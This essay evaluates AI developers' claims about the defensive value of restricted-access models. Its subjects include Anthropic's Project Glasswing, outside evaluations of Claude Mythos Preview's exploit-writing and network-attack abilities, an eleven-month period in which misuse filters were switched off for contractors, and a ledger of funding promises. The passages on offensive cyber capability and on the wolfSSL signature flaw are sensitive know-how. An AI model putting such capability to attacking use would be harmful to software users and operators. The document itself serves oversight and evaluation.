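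Suppose, for example, that the chance of another pandemic as costly as COVID-19 is 1% a year, from any cause, and that scientists with a new model could reduce the damage by 5%. The benefit would be worth about $7 billion a year. It would disappear if access to the model also raised the annual chance of a pandemic from 1% to about 1.05%. These inputs are invented, but in any similar case a small increase in risk would cancel a modest benefit.

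In the same calculation, the best argument for biodefense programs is that better vaccines and earlier warnings also protect people from natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, so they are valuable even if nobody ever attacks. This supports access for people who can develop countermeasures. It is a much weaker reason for general release, because most people can't run a clinical trial, and vetted laboratories could provide most of the protection.

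### What outside organizations count as evidence

Outside organizations have done far more to define evidence of danger than evidence of defensive value. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes a consensus among developers that a model needs closer scrutiny if it gives people with little scientific training significantly more help in creating biological threats than other available resources do. It recommends combining several kinds of tests and considering practical obstacles, such as getting access to a laboratory.

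The developers don't agree on what to compare their models with, though. In May 2025, Anthropic compared its models with what people could find online in 2023, while OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021. The Forum explains that using a fixed year stops the standard from slipping as other tools improve, but that the year may become outdated.

The brief sets no standard for defensive value, but the same requirements would work well for it. A developer could have some teams develop a countermeasure with the restricted model and others with the best public one, then record how long each team takes to produce a candidate that an outside laboratory confirms. This would measure what vetted access adds, though it would not cover trials or manufacture.

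SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, has helped Anthropic test its models and work out how attackers might use them. On one of SecureBio's virology tests, human experts scored 22.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%. Anthropic uses the result to assess danger, but the capability is dual-use, since vaccine laboratories also need knowledge of virology. The test can't show whether attackers or defenders would gain more from it.

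Other groups have focused on caution and independent checks. In *Risky Business*, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for treating ChatGPT agent as "High" in July 2025 without definitive proof that it was dangerous, and welcomed the use of outside testers. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, published on LessWrong, criticizes Anthropic for disclosing no third-party assessment of chemical and biological risk for that model, although Anthropic had given outsiders a near-final version to check for other dangers. The reviewers wanted independent verification because the company's judgment relied largely on subjective evidence.

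Tiered access also requires protecting the model from theft. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect models that could significantly help with novel weapons at roughly level 4 on a security scale from RAND, a research organization. But thezvi points out that Anthropic didn't require its own security to stop attacks by states. State programs are among the main attackers in Anthropic's novel-weapons scenario, and they wouldn't need to pass an identity check if they could steal the model.

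### Eleven months without filters

Access programs are designed on the assumption that the filters apply to everyone without an exemption. But in August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that the filters hadn't run on the platforms that data-labelling contractors use from May 2025 to April 2026. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

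That is nearly five times the roughly 10,000 exemptions for companies that Anthropic had described in February. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the records used to flag suspicious requests for review. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic acknowledged that such an attacker could probably have gotten a job as a red-teamer, someone paid to try to make a model misbehave.

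Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors and its own teams had written on these platforms:

| Transcripts flagged as high risk | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 | Not reported |
| From contractors' red-teaming | 378 | A random 30 |
| From other contractors | 62 | All |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read, though a few conversations could have had both harmful and harmless uses. Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

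This is reassuring about the 62, but less so about the red-teaming. An attacker hired as a red-teamer would have had a ready excuse for dangerous questions, and staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts (8%). Even if all 30 were harmless, about 35 of the 378 could have been real misuse without making that result very surprising. Reading the other 348 would have been little work compared with searching 133 million exchanges.

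Anthropic later raised its February risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) called this a quiet retroactive downgrade. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but the original rating had helped it conclude that the benefits justified the risks. It made that judgment while tens of thousands of people were using its models without the filters.

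The company also said the discovery made it more likely that it had other, similar problems it didn't know about. In February it had described regular tests that sent the same prompts through its own service and two cloud platforms to check that the filters worked everywhere. Those tests missed the contractors' platforms. A more reliable check would start with a list of every route to the model, including those for staff and vendors, and have an outsider test each route with a request the filters should block.

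## Using outside reviews of the claims

Several outside organizations have examined Claude Mythos Preview, and most agree with Anthropic that it is unusually good at attacking software. They have done much less to study whether it made anyone safer. A favorable review by an independent expert may therefore be no evidence of a defensive benefit, so it helps to check what the reviewers had access to and which question they tried to answer.

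### Who tested the model and who read about it

The UK government's AI Security Institute evaluated Mythos Preview using its own tests. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, describes continued improvement on hacking challenges and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. The model also has results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two academic tests of exploit writing.

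Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, based *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) on public evidence, including test scores, vulnerability records and statements by Glasswing partners.

| Reviewer | Question | Method | Result | Ties to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Can the model carry out cyberattacks on its own? | Hacking challenges and simulated networks | A step up from earlier models | Needed access from Anthropic |
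| ExploitBench and ExploitGym teams | Can it turn a known flaw into a working exploit? | 41 and 898 real flaws | The strongest model as of May 2026 | Anthropic supported both projects |
| Epoch AI | Did Anthropic exaggerate its cyber abilities? | Public evidence, including about fifteen tests | A clear jump in exploiting flaws, an unclear one in finding them | None stated in the review |

Anthropic's support for the two academic tests is a reason to want the underlying data, though it doesn't make the results wrong. ExploitBench has published its complete test runs for other models. For the version of Mythos Preview that partners used, Epoch AI found only average scores on the project's website, so outsiders can't recheck the most important result in the same way.

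Anthropic told Platformer that before launching Glasswing, it also briefed US officials on what Mythos could do for attackers and defenders. The officials included staff of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which works with companies to test new models. A briefing passes on the developer's own findings, so it is weaker evidence than a test that officials ran themselves.

Reviewers also don't always test the version that customers get. The AI Security Institute initially found that Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level challenges and took over a simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. In May the institute tested a newer version, which took over the same network in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before,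 in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI's first results for Mythos understated what the Glasswing partners' model could do. Epoch AI explains that the partners had been using the stronger version since April 7. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) said of the later results that Mythos appeared to have gained new capabilities. Some people also concluded that Mythos Preview was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, partly because they had compared GPT-5.5 with the weaker version or used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

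### A clear jump in exploits and an unclear one in discovery

To measure the jump, Epoch AI combined the results of about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), which would have reached that level in about November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

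Epoch AI couldn't do the same for finding flaws because it knew of no test of this skill on source code where the best models still had much room to improve. The closest it found was a private Anthropic test in which a model must crash open-source programs. Mythos Preview succeeded 76.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. That is a real improvement, but the score also depends on skill at writing exploits, and outsiders can't run the test.

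Epoch AI counted public vulnerability records at 21 organizations that used Mythos Preview. In April, the number of high-severity and critical flaws was 2.4 times its 2025 level, and in May it was 3.6 times that level. Vulnerabilities often take a while to appear in public records, so Epoch AI expected further increases.

Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in credits, so the increase doesn't show that the model was much better at finding flaws. If, hypothetically, the organizations tripled their search effort and findings rose in proportion to that effort, the better model would account for only a 20% improvement, and the extra effort for the rest. Separating the two causes requires knowing how much the organizations spent before and after April.

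The partners' own accounts suggest that Mythos was very capable:

- Mozilla considered it as good as elite security researchers.
- Palo Alto Networks said frontier models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks.
- Amazon's cloud division, AWS, said it was better than earlier models and found room for improvement even in well-tested systems.

Epoch AI cautions that these companies received free credits and aren't entirely neutral. Palo Alto Networks' result covers several models, including some from OpenAI, so it can't be credited to Mythos alone.

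Mozilla reported that the model didn't uncover entirely new classes of vulnerabilities. This is mildly good news for defenders because it fits Stamos's optimistic view that they could eventually run out of flaws to fix, but it is only one company's experience with one model.

Some evidence also suggests that earlier models could have done much of the work. The startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. Recognizing a flaw may be much easier than finding it, depending on how much surrounding code the model has to search. Epoch AI also noted that Mythos Preview found only one vulnerability, of low severity, in curl, which other AI tools had already scanned. Epoch AI inferred that those tools seemed to have found everything else that Mythos could find.

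The inference about curl now looks too strong. In November, curl received reports from Anthropic's scanner that included five more low-severity vulnerabilities, so earlier scans had evidently missed some. Curl is also one of the most heavily audited projects in the world, and a new model may find much more in software that nobody has checked carefully.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery probably lay mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws mattered. It rejected the view that the model's cyber abilities were just hype. It wrote that if such abilities became widely available, people would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

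### What the difference means for a defensive claim

Attackers need working exploits, while defenders mainly need to find flaws and fix them. If a new model is far better at writing exploits but only slightly better at finding flaws, attackers may gain more from it than defenders do. In the earlier formula, attackers' success would rise a lot while the share of harm defenders prevent would hardly change.

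Better exploit writing helps defenders confirm suspected flaws. Suppose half of an older model's reports are false, compared with 10% of a new model's. To find 90 real flaws, reviewers would have to read 180 reports from the older model but 100 from the new one. For maintainers who are short of time, having fewer false reports to read could be worth more than a longer list of flaws.

The evidence for better judgment about severity is weaker. Epoch AI points out that Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into a serious attack, which helped Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks decide which minor bugs to fix. But in Anthropic's open-source scan, reviewers disagreed with more than a third of the model's high and critical ratings. The model may have judged severity better than its predecessors but still too unreliably for a maintainer to trust its ratings.

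If the extra spending explains most of the discoveries, Anthropic could have achieved much of the benefit by giving defenders the same credits for an already public model. That would have helped more organizations without giving anyone a better attack tool. The argument for Glasswing would then depend on the flaws only Mythos could find and the time it saved in checking them.

Epoch AI's result is still good support for Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos Preview from the public in April. A large jump in exploit writing makes general release more dangerous, and an uncertain jump in vulnerability discovery means defenders without access lost less. The result is weaker support for the claim that Mythos was necessary to protect the world's software.

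### Attack tests listed beside defensive results

In its May update on Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that its partners' results fitted with external testers' experience of the model. It then listed four items:

| Item in Anthropic's list | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| AI Security Institute simulations | Carry out attacks on networks |
| Mozilla's work on Firefox | Find flaws, which Mozilla then repaired |
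| XBOW's test | Exploit flaws in web applications |
| ExploitBench and ExploitGym | Turn known flaws into exploits |

Only Mozilla's result comes from defensive work. Anthropic described the other tests accurately, and they confirm that the model was powerful. But a reader who sees them right after the partners' results could easily count them as three more signs that defenders benefited. They are at least as much evidence of what attackers could do with the model.

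ExploitBench and ExploitGym don't measure how well the model finds flaws, because both give it a description of the flaw at the start. ExploitBench measures how far the model gets toward running its own code inside the browser engine V8, with standard protections switched on. ExploitGym covers V8, the Linux kernel and other programs, with those protections switched off. Neither test requires the model to write a patch.

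The institute's simulated networks had no security staff or monitoring. Tom Quinn of the news site DIGIT reported that the institute couldn't determine whether Mythos Preview could meaningfully attack well-defended systems. The tests don't show how much protection ordinary security measures still provide against an attacker using the model, or how much those measures would improve if defenders had it too.

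Some outside tests do measure defensive skill. Microsoft's CTI-REALM is the only test in Epoch AI's collection that is explicitly about defense. A model reads reports about attackers' methods and writes rules for detecting them in a computer system's activity logs, and it is scored on how well the rules work. This task and the repair tests by Heldt and colleagues are much closer to a security team's daily work than writing an exploit is.

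But a high score on such a test doesn't measure how much defenders gain from access, because a security team may already have good detection rules, or another model may write equally good ones. Microsoft is also a Glasswing partner, so its test isn't fully independent evidence about Mythos. The only Mythos score in Epoch AI's collection comes from the weaker, early version.

The AI Security Institute could better assess whether Mythos helps defenders more than attackers by adding defenders to its simulations. Some teams would defend a network with Mythos and others with the best public model, while attackers used the same tools against both groups. Repeating the exercise with Mythos on the attackers' side as well would let the institute compare what each side gains. Thirty runs of each kind would be far more informative than ten, because a model with a true success rate of 50% will succeed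 in three or fewer of ten attempts about one time in six.

### What policy researchers and commentators concluded

The most favorable reviews mostly concern Anthropic's caution. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs at thezvi, wrote that AI had crossed a threshold at which its cyber abilities were "quite scary". His *Claude Mythos #3* presents Project Glasswing as a necessary response. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy saw a similar danger. Its *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Glasswing as a differential access program meant to reduce the risks of broad access, and urges policymakers to treat Mythos as a national security risk.

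These verdicts deserve weight because the institute's tests and Epoch AI's analysis both support the premise that the model was dangerous. But the verdicts endorse Glasswing as an alternative to general release, and they provide little evidence of how many people it protected. IAPS also had reason to welcome an example of differential access, because it had recommended this approach before Glasswing existed. Still, in their Lawfare article, IAPS researchers Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt wanted a concrete plan for turning access into protection.

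The skeptics had less evidence than the supporters, but one of their complaints is still valid. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a critic who suspected hype because outsiders couldn't evaluate the model. The institute's tests partly answer this. The critic also said it was unclear under what conditions the model had found flaws and how much people had helped, and this is still unclear for most partners' results.

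Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, helped raise the alarm about Mythos with a video. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he later put himself at "50/50" on that question. Epoch AI's distinction between discovering vulnerabilities and exploiting them suggests why it was hard to settle, since someone could be right about the exploits and wrong about discovery.

Two researchers at GovAI assessed Anthropic's new safety policy in early 2026, before Glasswing. At first they reacted negatively, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. They became more positive on closer reading, partly because no other frontier developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. But they warned that Anthropic would "effectively be grading its own homework". They also noticed that the new version removed references to cyber operations without explanation.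 They didn't assess defensive benefits, so their approval of Risk Reports shouldn't count as approval of the case about those benefits that Anthropic later made in them.

Mowshowitz addressed the benefits chapter of the August Risk Report directly. He saw some merit in several of Anthropic's claims and could see both sides of the argument. But he replied "They would think that" to Anthropic's conclusion that its work passed a cost-benefit test, since no company can be objective about whether its own existence is good for the world.

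The chapter belongs in the report because Anthropic's policy requires an explanation of whether the benefits justify the risks, and leaving it out would only hide the reasoning. He also wondered whether it should be included, but his objection is a better argument for having someone else check it.

He called himself a big fan of the rest of the report because Anthropic had revealed embarrassing failures that it could have kept to itself. Candor about failures makes a company's other statements somewhat more believable, but it doesn't replace measurement, since Anthropic may be entirely honest about a benefit it has never measured.

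In October, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still be inadequate. Preferring Glasswing to a competitor's program therefore doesn't establish that either program did enough.

### What formal review leaves out

Under Anthropic's policy, external reviewers assess the risk analysis, evaluate the company's redactions, and suggest ways to reduce risk further. The policy doesn't include the benefits case in their review.

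The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review, but The Next Web pointed out that the Trust had not done so when the August report came out. Mowshowitz thought it should at least ask for one next time.

METR has nevertheless reviewed parts of both Risk Reports. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small internal survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR found the evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion because later evidence, including its own tests, supported it.

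A defensive-benefit claim could easily also be correct but poorly supported. A reviewer who checked the survey behind Anthropic's Glasswing figures might find similar mistakes or find that the figures are sound.

METR reviewed the August report's chapter on misalignment in October and its chapter on automated research in November. For the November review, METR had extensive nonpublic data and Anthropic's internal version of the report. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

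None of the three reviews is about the benefits case, which is in section 6.2 of the February report and section 5.3 of the August report. So "METR reviewed the Risk Report" doesn't mean that METR checked whether Glasswing's benefits justified anything.

Greater access also made METR's evidence harder to publish. The October review had no redactions, but in November METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss, so readers at least know that someone outside the company has seen that evidence.

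Evidence of defensive benefits should be easier to publish. The median time to patch a flaw, or the share of users who have installed a fix, wouldn't help a competitor train a better model. Once the flaws are public and widely patched, these figures wouldn't help attackers much either.

Anthropic already has outside evaluators who could check its claims about defensive benefits. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's, and that SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also working as evaluators. It says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. These arrangements partly address GovAI's criticism that Anthropic could do more to support outside reviewers. However, Anthropic described the evaluators' task as reaching conclusions about the risks of building its models.

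For example, outside evaluators could check the foreword to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which says that defenders found more than 33,000 serious flaws "before attackers could exploit them". To test the quoted part, which is a claim about attackers as well as defenders, evaluators could draw a random sample of a few hundred flaws, ask the affected organizations for their security logs, and look for break-ins that used those flaws before they were patched. Logs are often incomplete, so finding no break-ins wouldn't prove the claim, but even a few confirmed break-ins would show that it is too strong.

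## Checking whether promised defensive programs were delivered

Promises are easier to check than claims about prevented attacks, because anyone can look up whether a developer published a report on time or ask a foundation whether a donation arrived. Developers usually make such promises at a launch, when the promises help justify a decision about release or access.

### How to record a promise

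A useful ledger has one row for each promise, listing its exact wording, date, amount, deadline and current status, and who outside the company could confirm delivery.

Small differences in wording can change what a developer owes. In the post that launched Project Glasswing, Anthropic committed "up to $100M in usage credits", but later in the post it mentioned a "commitment of $100M". If partners used $10 million in credits, Anthropic would have kept the first promise but broken the second.

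Credits are also worth less than cash because the recipient can't use them to pay an engineer, and they cost the developer only what it spends to run the model. At Anthropic's price for Mythos Preview, $100 million buys 4 trillion input tokens (short pieces of text) or 800 billion output tokens. If running the model cost a hypothetical 40% of that price, the full $100 million in credits would cost Anthropic $40 million.

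Reports can also confuse being invited to a program with having access to it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reported that Anthropic had opened access to the new group, but Anthropic had written that each organization still had to meet its security requirements. An invited organization may not get access, or may get it and hardly use it.

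The table shows where the main promises stood in early December 2026.

| Promise | Made | Deadline | Who could confirm it | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: "up to $100M in usage credits" | April 2026 | None | Glasswing partners | Impossible to tell |
| Anthropic: "$4M in direct donations" | April 2026 | None | Linux Foundation, Apache | Delivered |
| Anthropic: public report "within 90 days" | April 2026 | July 6 | Anyone | Delivered |
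| Anthropic: "practical recommendations" with security organizations | April 2026 | None | Those organizations | Partly delivered |
| Anthropic: "much more detail" after patches are widely deployed | May 2026 | None | Anyone | Partly delivered |
| Anthropic: "full technical analysis" of the wolfSSL flaw | May 2026 | "in the coming weeks" | wolfSSL | Partly delivered |
| Anthropic: support for maintainers through Alpha-Omega | May 2026 | None | Alpha-Omega, maintainers | Partly delivered |
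| Anthropic: about 150 more organizations in Glasswing | June 2026 | None | Those organizations | Partly delivered |
| Anthropic: $35 million in credits, with recipients named | August 2026 | "in the coming weeks" | Recipients | Impossible to tell |
| OpenAI: $1 million in cybersecurity grants | 2023 | None | Recipients | Impossible to tell |
| OpenAI: free scanning for selected open-source projects | Late 2025 | None | Maintainers | Partly delivered |
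| OpenAI: $10 million in API credits | February 2026 | None | Recipients | Partly delivered |
| OpenAI: $1 billion for defenders of essential services | September 2026 | About six months | Utilities, local governments | Not due yet |
| Google: "technical papers and reports" on CodeMender | October 2025 | "in the coming months" | Anyone | Impossible to tell |
| Google: CodeMender for "all software developers" | October 2025 | None | Any developer | Delivered, as a paid product |

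### Donations that the recipients confirm

Anthropic's $4 million in donations is the clearest case, because Anthropic named the recipients and amounts and wrote in April that it had already donated the money. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* confirms $2.5 million for Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, two security initiatives that it hosts. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many widely used open-source projects, confirmed the other $1.5 million. The Linux Foundation knows whether the money arrived, though as a Glasswing partner it isn't neutral about the program.

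It is less clear how much of this money was new. Three weeks before Glasswing, the Linux Foundation (2026) had announced $12.5 million in grants for the same two initiatives from Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. AWS put its share at $2.5 million. Microsoft owns GitHub, and Google DeepMind is part of Google, so the grants came from five companies. If each gave an equal amount, Anthropic's share was also $2.5 million, the same sum for the same recipients as in April. These may still be two donations, but the Linux Foundation would need to confirm that before they could be added together.

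Anthropic's money for the Apache Software Foundation could also be counted twice. In one announcement, Apache said it planned to spend $1.5 million from Anthropic on build systems, security processes, project services and community support. In another, it described $1.5 million from Anthropic as the start of a Responsible AI Initiative, which will run for at least three years and aims to raise $10 million. These are probably the same donation. The initiative also received $250,000 from Alpha-Omega, which Anthropic funds too, so some of Anthropic's money could appear in both foundations' totals.

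### Credits without a record of use

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how much of the $100 million in credits its partners have used. In August, it said it had given credits to the open-source security foundations in the program, but didn't say how many. In the same post, it announced the $35 million Defender Advantage Fund and promised details of the first recipients within weeks. It doesn't seem to have named any in the 15 weeks since, though some recipients may already have their credits. Anthropic didn't explain whether the fund is in addition to the $100 million or could draw on what was left of it.

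OpenAI made a single promise of $10 million in credits, which it mentioned in both February and April. It named the first four recipients: Socket and Semgrep, which work on software supply chain security, and Calif and Trail of Bits, which employ vulnerability researchers. Calif and Trail of Bits later did work that outsiders can check, but it was under a separate program, Patch the Planet, so readers can't tell how much of it the credits paid for.

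OpenAI's 2023 grants are even harder to trace. The $1 million would have covered 100 grants of $10,000, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the total it paid out.

The promise of $1 billion is more specific. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*, explains that it is credit for OpenAI's own products, which OpenAI wants defenders to use within six months, or by about early March 2027. By September, OpenAI had approved 2,000 organizations and workspaces of all kinds for its Daybreak cyber program. Even if it found 2,000 eligible utilities, banks, local governments and open-source projects, each would have to use $500,000 of credit on average to use the full amount, which a small water utility would probably struggle to do.

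Earlier in 2026, after attacks on US water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, along with access and technical help. Pogorelec reports that their teams wrote patches and confirmed that they worked while the water systems stayed in operation. This report is better evidence of a defensive benefit than the amount of credit offered, and confirmation from a named utility would strengthen it.

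### Reports and technical details

Anthropic met the one fixed deadline it had set itself, which was to report on Glasswing within 90 days. It published an update on May 22, halfway through that period. The update didn't include the number of flaws that partners had repaired, but Anthropic had promised to report only the fixes it could disclose.

Anthropic has only partly delivered the practical recommendations. In the update, it advised software developers to release fixes sooner and organizations to install them sooner, but acknowledged that this advice was "not new". It had promised to write the recommendations with leading security organizations, but this advice was its own.

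Anthropic has also published more detail about individual open-source flaws on its disclosure dashboard. Nothing similar seems to have appeared for the flaws that partners found in their own software, apart from the survey totals in October. Anthropic said it would fulfill this promise once patches are widely deployed, but it never defined "widely deployed", so the promise has no fixed deadline.

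The wolfSSL analysis is a good example of a mostly kept promise. The public entry, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*, clearly explains the cause of the vulnerability. Every certificate states which method its issuer used to sign it. wolfSSL relied on that statement when deciding whether to hash the certificate's contents, so a forger could name a method that made the library skip the hash. The signature check then no longer depended on the contents, and the forger could produce a passing signature from public information. Anthropic also suggested a fix.

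The entry doesn't include a working demonstration, but Anthropic offers one on request. Anthropic is also withholding the file behind the entry's hash, because the file mentions other flaws that are still secret. That is a legitimate reason, but until Anthropic publishes the file, nobody can use the hash to confirm that the company recorded this analysis in March.

It is also unclear when the analysis became public. The entry gives June 2 as the date, 11 days after Anthropic's promise. But Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, a post for VulnCheck, reported that Anthropic hadn't updated its ledger of findings between May 22 and about the start of September. He warned that the ledger's reveal dates don't always match when the details appeared there. If that is true of this entry, readers waited about three months.

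wolfSSL's developers provide some of the best evidence from any recipient. wolfSSL wrote that Mythos Preview's findings led to eight CVE records and a new release. It already spent thousands of dollars a month on tests with Claude Opus and other models, and none of them had found what Mythos did. Because the older tools had run on the same code, this is real evidence about the counterfactual, though for only one library.

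### Access and help for maintainers

At least some organizations joined Glasswing after the June expansion. SiliconANGLE cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received access, and Oxide Computer Company (2026) announced on July 28 that it was joining. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how many of the roughly 150 organizations met its requirements, so the expansion counts as partly delivered. There is a little more evidence that the first group used the model, because Anthropic wrote in June that every member had begun using it at large scale within weeks.

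In June, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even full delivery, to about 200 organizations, would have reached at most 0.1% of these defenders.

The promised support for maintainers through Alpha-Omega has been partly delivered. The recipient has confirmed the funding, but there is little public evidence of what it has done for maintainers who have to sort through bug reports. Anthropic's free scanning service won't help the most overloaded maintainers. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), the service is for established projects that can already keep up with verified serious reports, and new projects usually don't qualify. These rules make sense for a service that sends unchecked reports, but the maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down need a different kind of help.

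Part of OpenAI's plan for free scans has become Patch the Planet, which improves on the plan by also giving projects help from engineers. It is unclear how many projects have received free automatic scans without an engineer.

In October 2025, Popa and Flynn said only that they hoped to make CodeMender available to all developers. Google Cloud now offers it worldwide to any developer who pays for the tokens they use. Open-source projects in OSS-Fuzz can get its patches for free.

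Whether the promised technical papers were delivered is harder to judge. Popa and Flynn promised "papers and reports" without describing them, and Google has published documentation and blog posts about CodeMender, some with test results. A blog post might count as a report, but a technical paper would clearly fulfill the promise.

### Why no promise counts as broken

None of the 15 promises in the table is marked "not delivered". The developers deserve some credit for that, since they made donations, published results and opened programs. But few of the promises could have been marked that way, because only two have a specific deadline. Three are due in the coming "weeks" or "months", and ten have no deadline. Anthropic, for example, has set no deadline for publishing anything about its credits.

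Anthropic has continued to report on Glasswing since the launch, but unevenly. It mentions dashboard updates on August 26, October 2 and November 2. If the August update was the first since May, it came after a gap of 96 days, and the next two each followed after about a month. When VulnCheck criticized the program in November, Anthropic didn't respond to Poireault before he published his article.

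Anthropic hasn't kept all its pages up to date. On December 1, *Claude Project Glasswing* still carried a "new" label and described Mythos Preview as the company's most capable model for coding. The page repeats the $100 million and $4 million commitments from April but doesn't report how much partners have spent.

Promises can also become hard to track when a program changes its name. On October 6, Anthropic announced that Glasswing members would move to the Specialized Access level of its Cyber Verification Program. The announcement doesn't mention their remaining credits, although Anthropic had said in April that participants would pay for Mythos Preview once the research preview ended. OpenAI's Aardvark became Codex Security, and its Trusted Access program became Daybreak. A ledger should therefore keep each promise under its original name, add the new one, and leave the row open until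 someone can show what happened to it.

Making a promised program part of a paid product can count as delivering it. CodeMender reached far more developers that way, and a product with paying customers may last longer than a grant program. But charging for the program changes who benefits. Customers of Anthropic's code scanner pay the usual token price for scans with Mythos 5, a price that a bank can afford more easily than a volunteer can.

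### The developers' reasons for delay

Anthropic mainly blames a shortage of people to check findings. It wrote in October that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity", and it gives the same reason on its dashboard. It has also delayed wider access because its safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic expanded the access program in October, a reasonable 46 days after promising to do so in the "coming weeks". Google said in 2025 that it was releasing CodeMender's patches gradually because mistakes in security code can have serious consequences.

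These are good reasons to take time over patches and to keep unpatched flaws secret, but they don't explain why Anthropic can't publish how many credits partners have used, which its billing system should show. Delay can also mean that a report arrives too late to help with the repair. Garrity found that 18 flaws had already been patched before Anthropic reported them.

The shortage of people also raises doubts about developers' choice of what to give. In April, Anthropic promised up to 25 times as much in credits as in cash. Credits pay for more use of a model, which produces more findings for people to check, while cash can pay people to check them. At an assumed annual cost of $200,000 per engineer, $4 million in cash would employ 20 engineers for a year. Credits help with some of the later work, since many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches, but maintainers still have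 to review those patches.

By October, Anthropic (2026) had acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Anthropic's new program for critical infrastructure provides both models and on-site engineers, which is closer to what these defenders lack than models alone.
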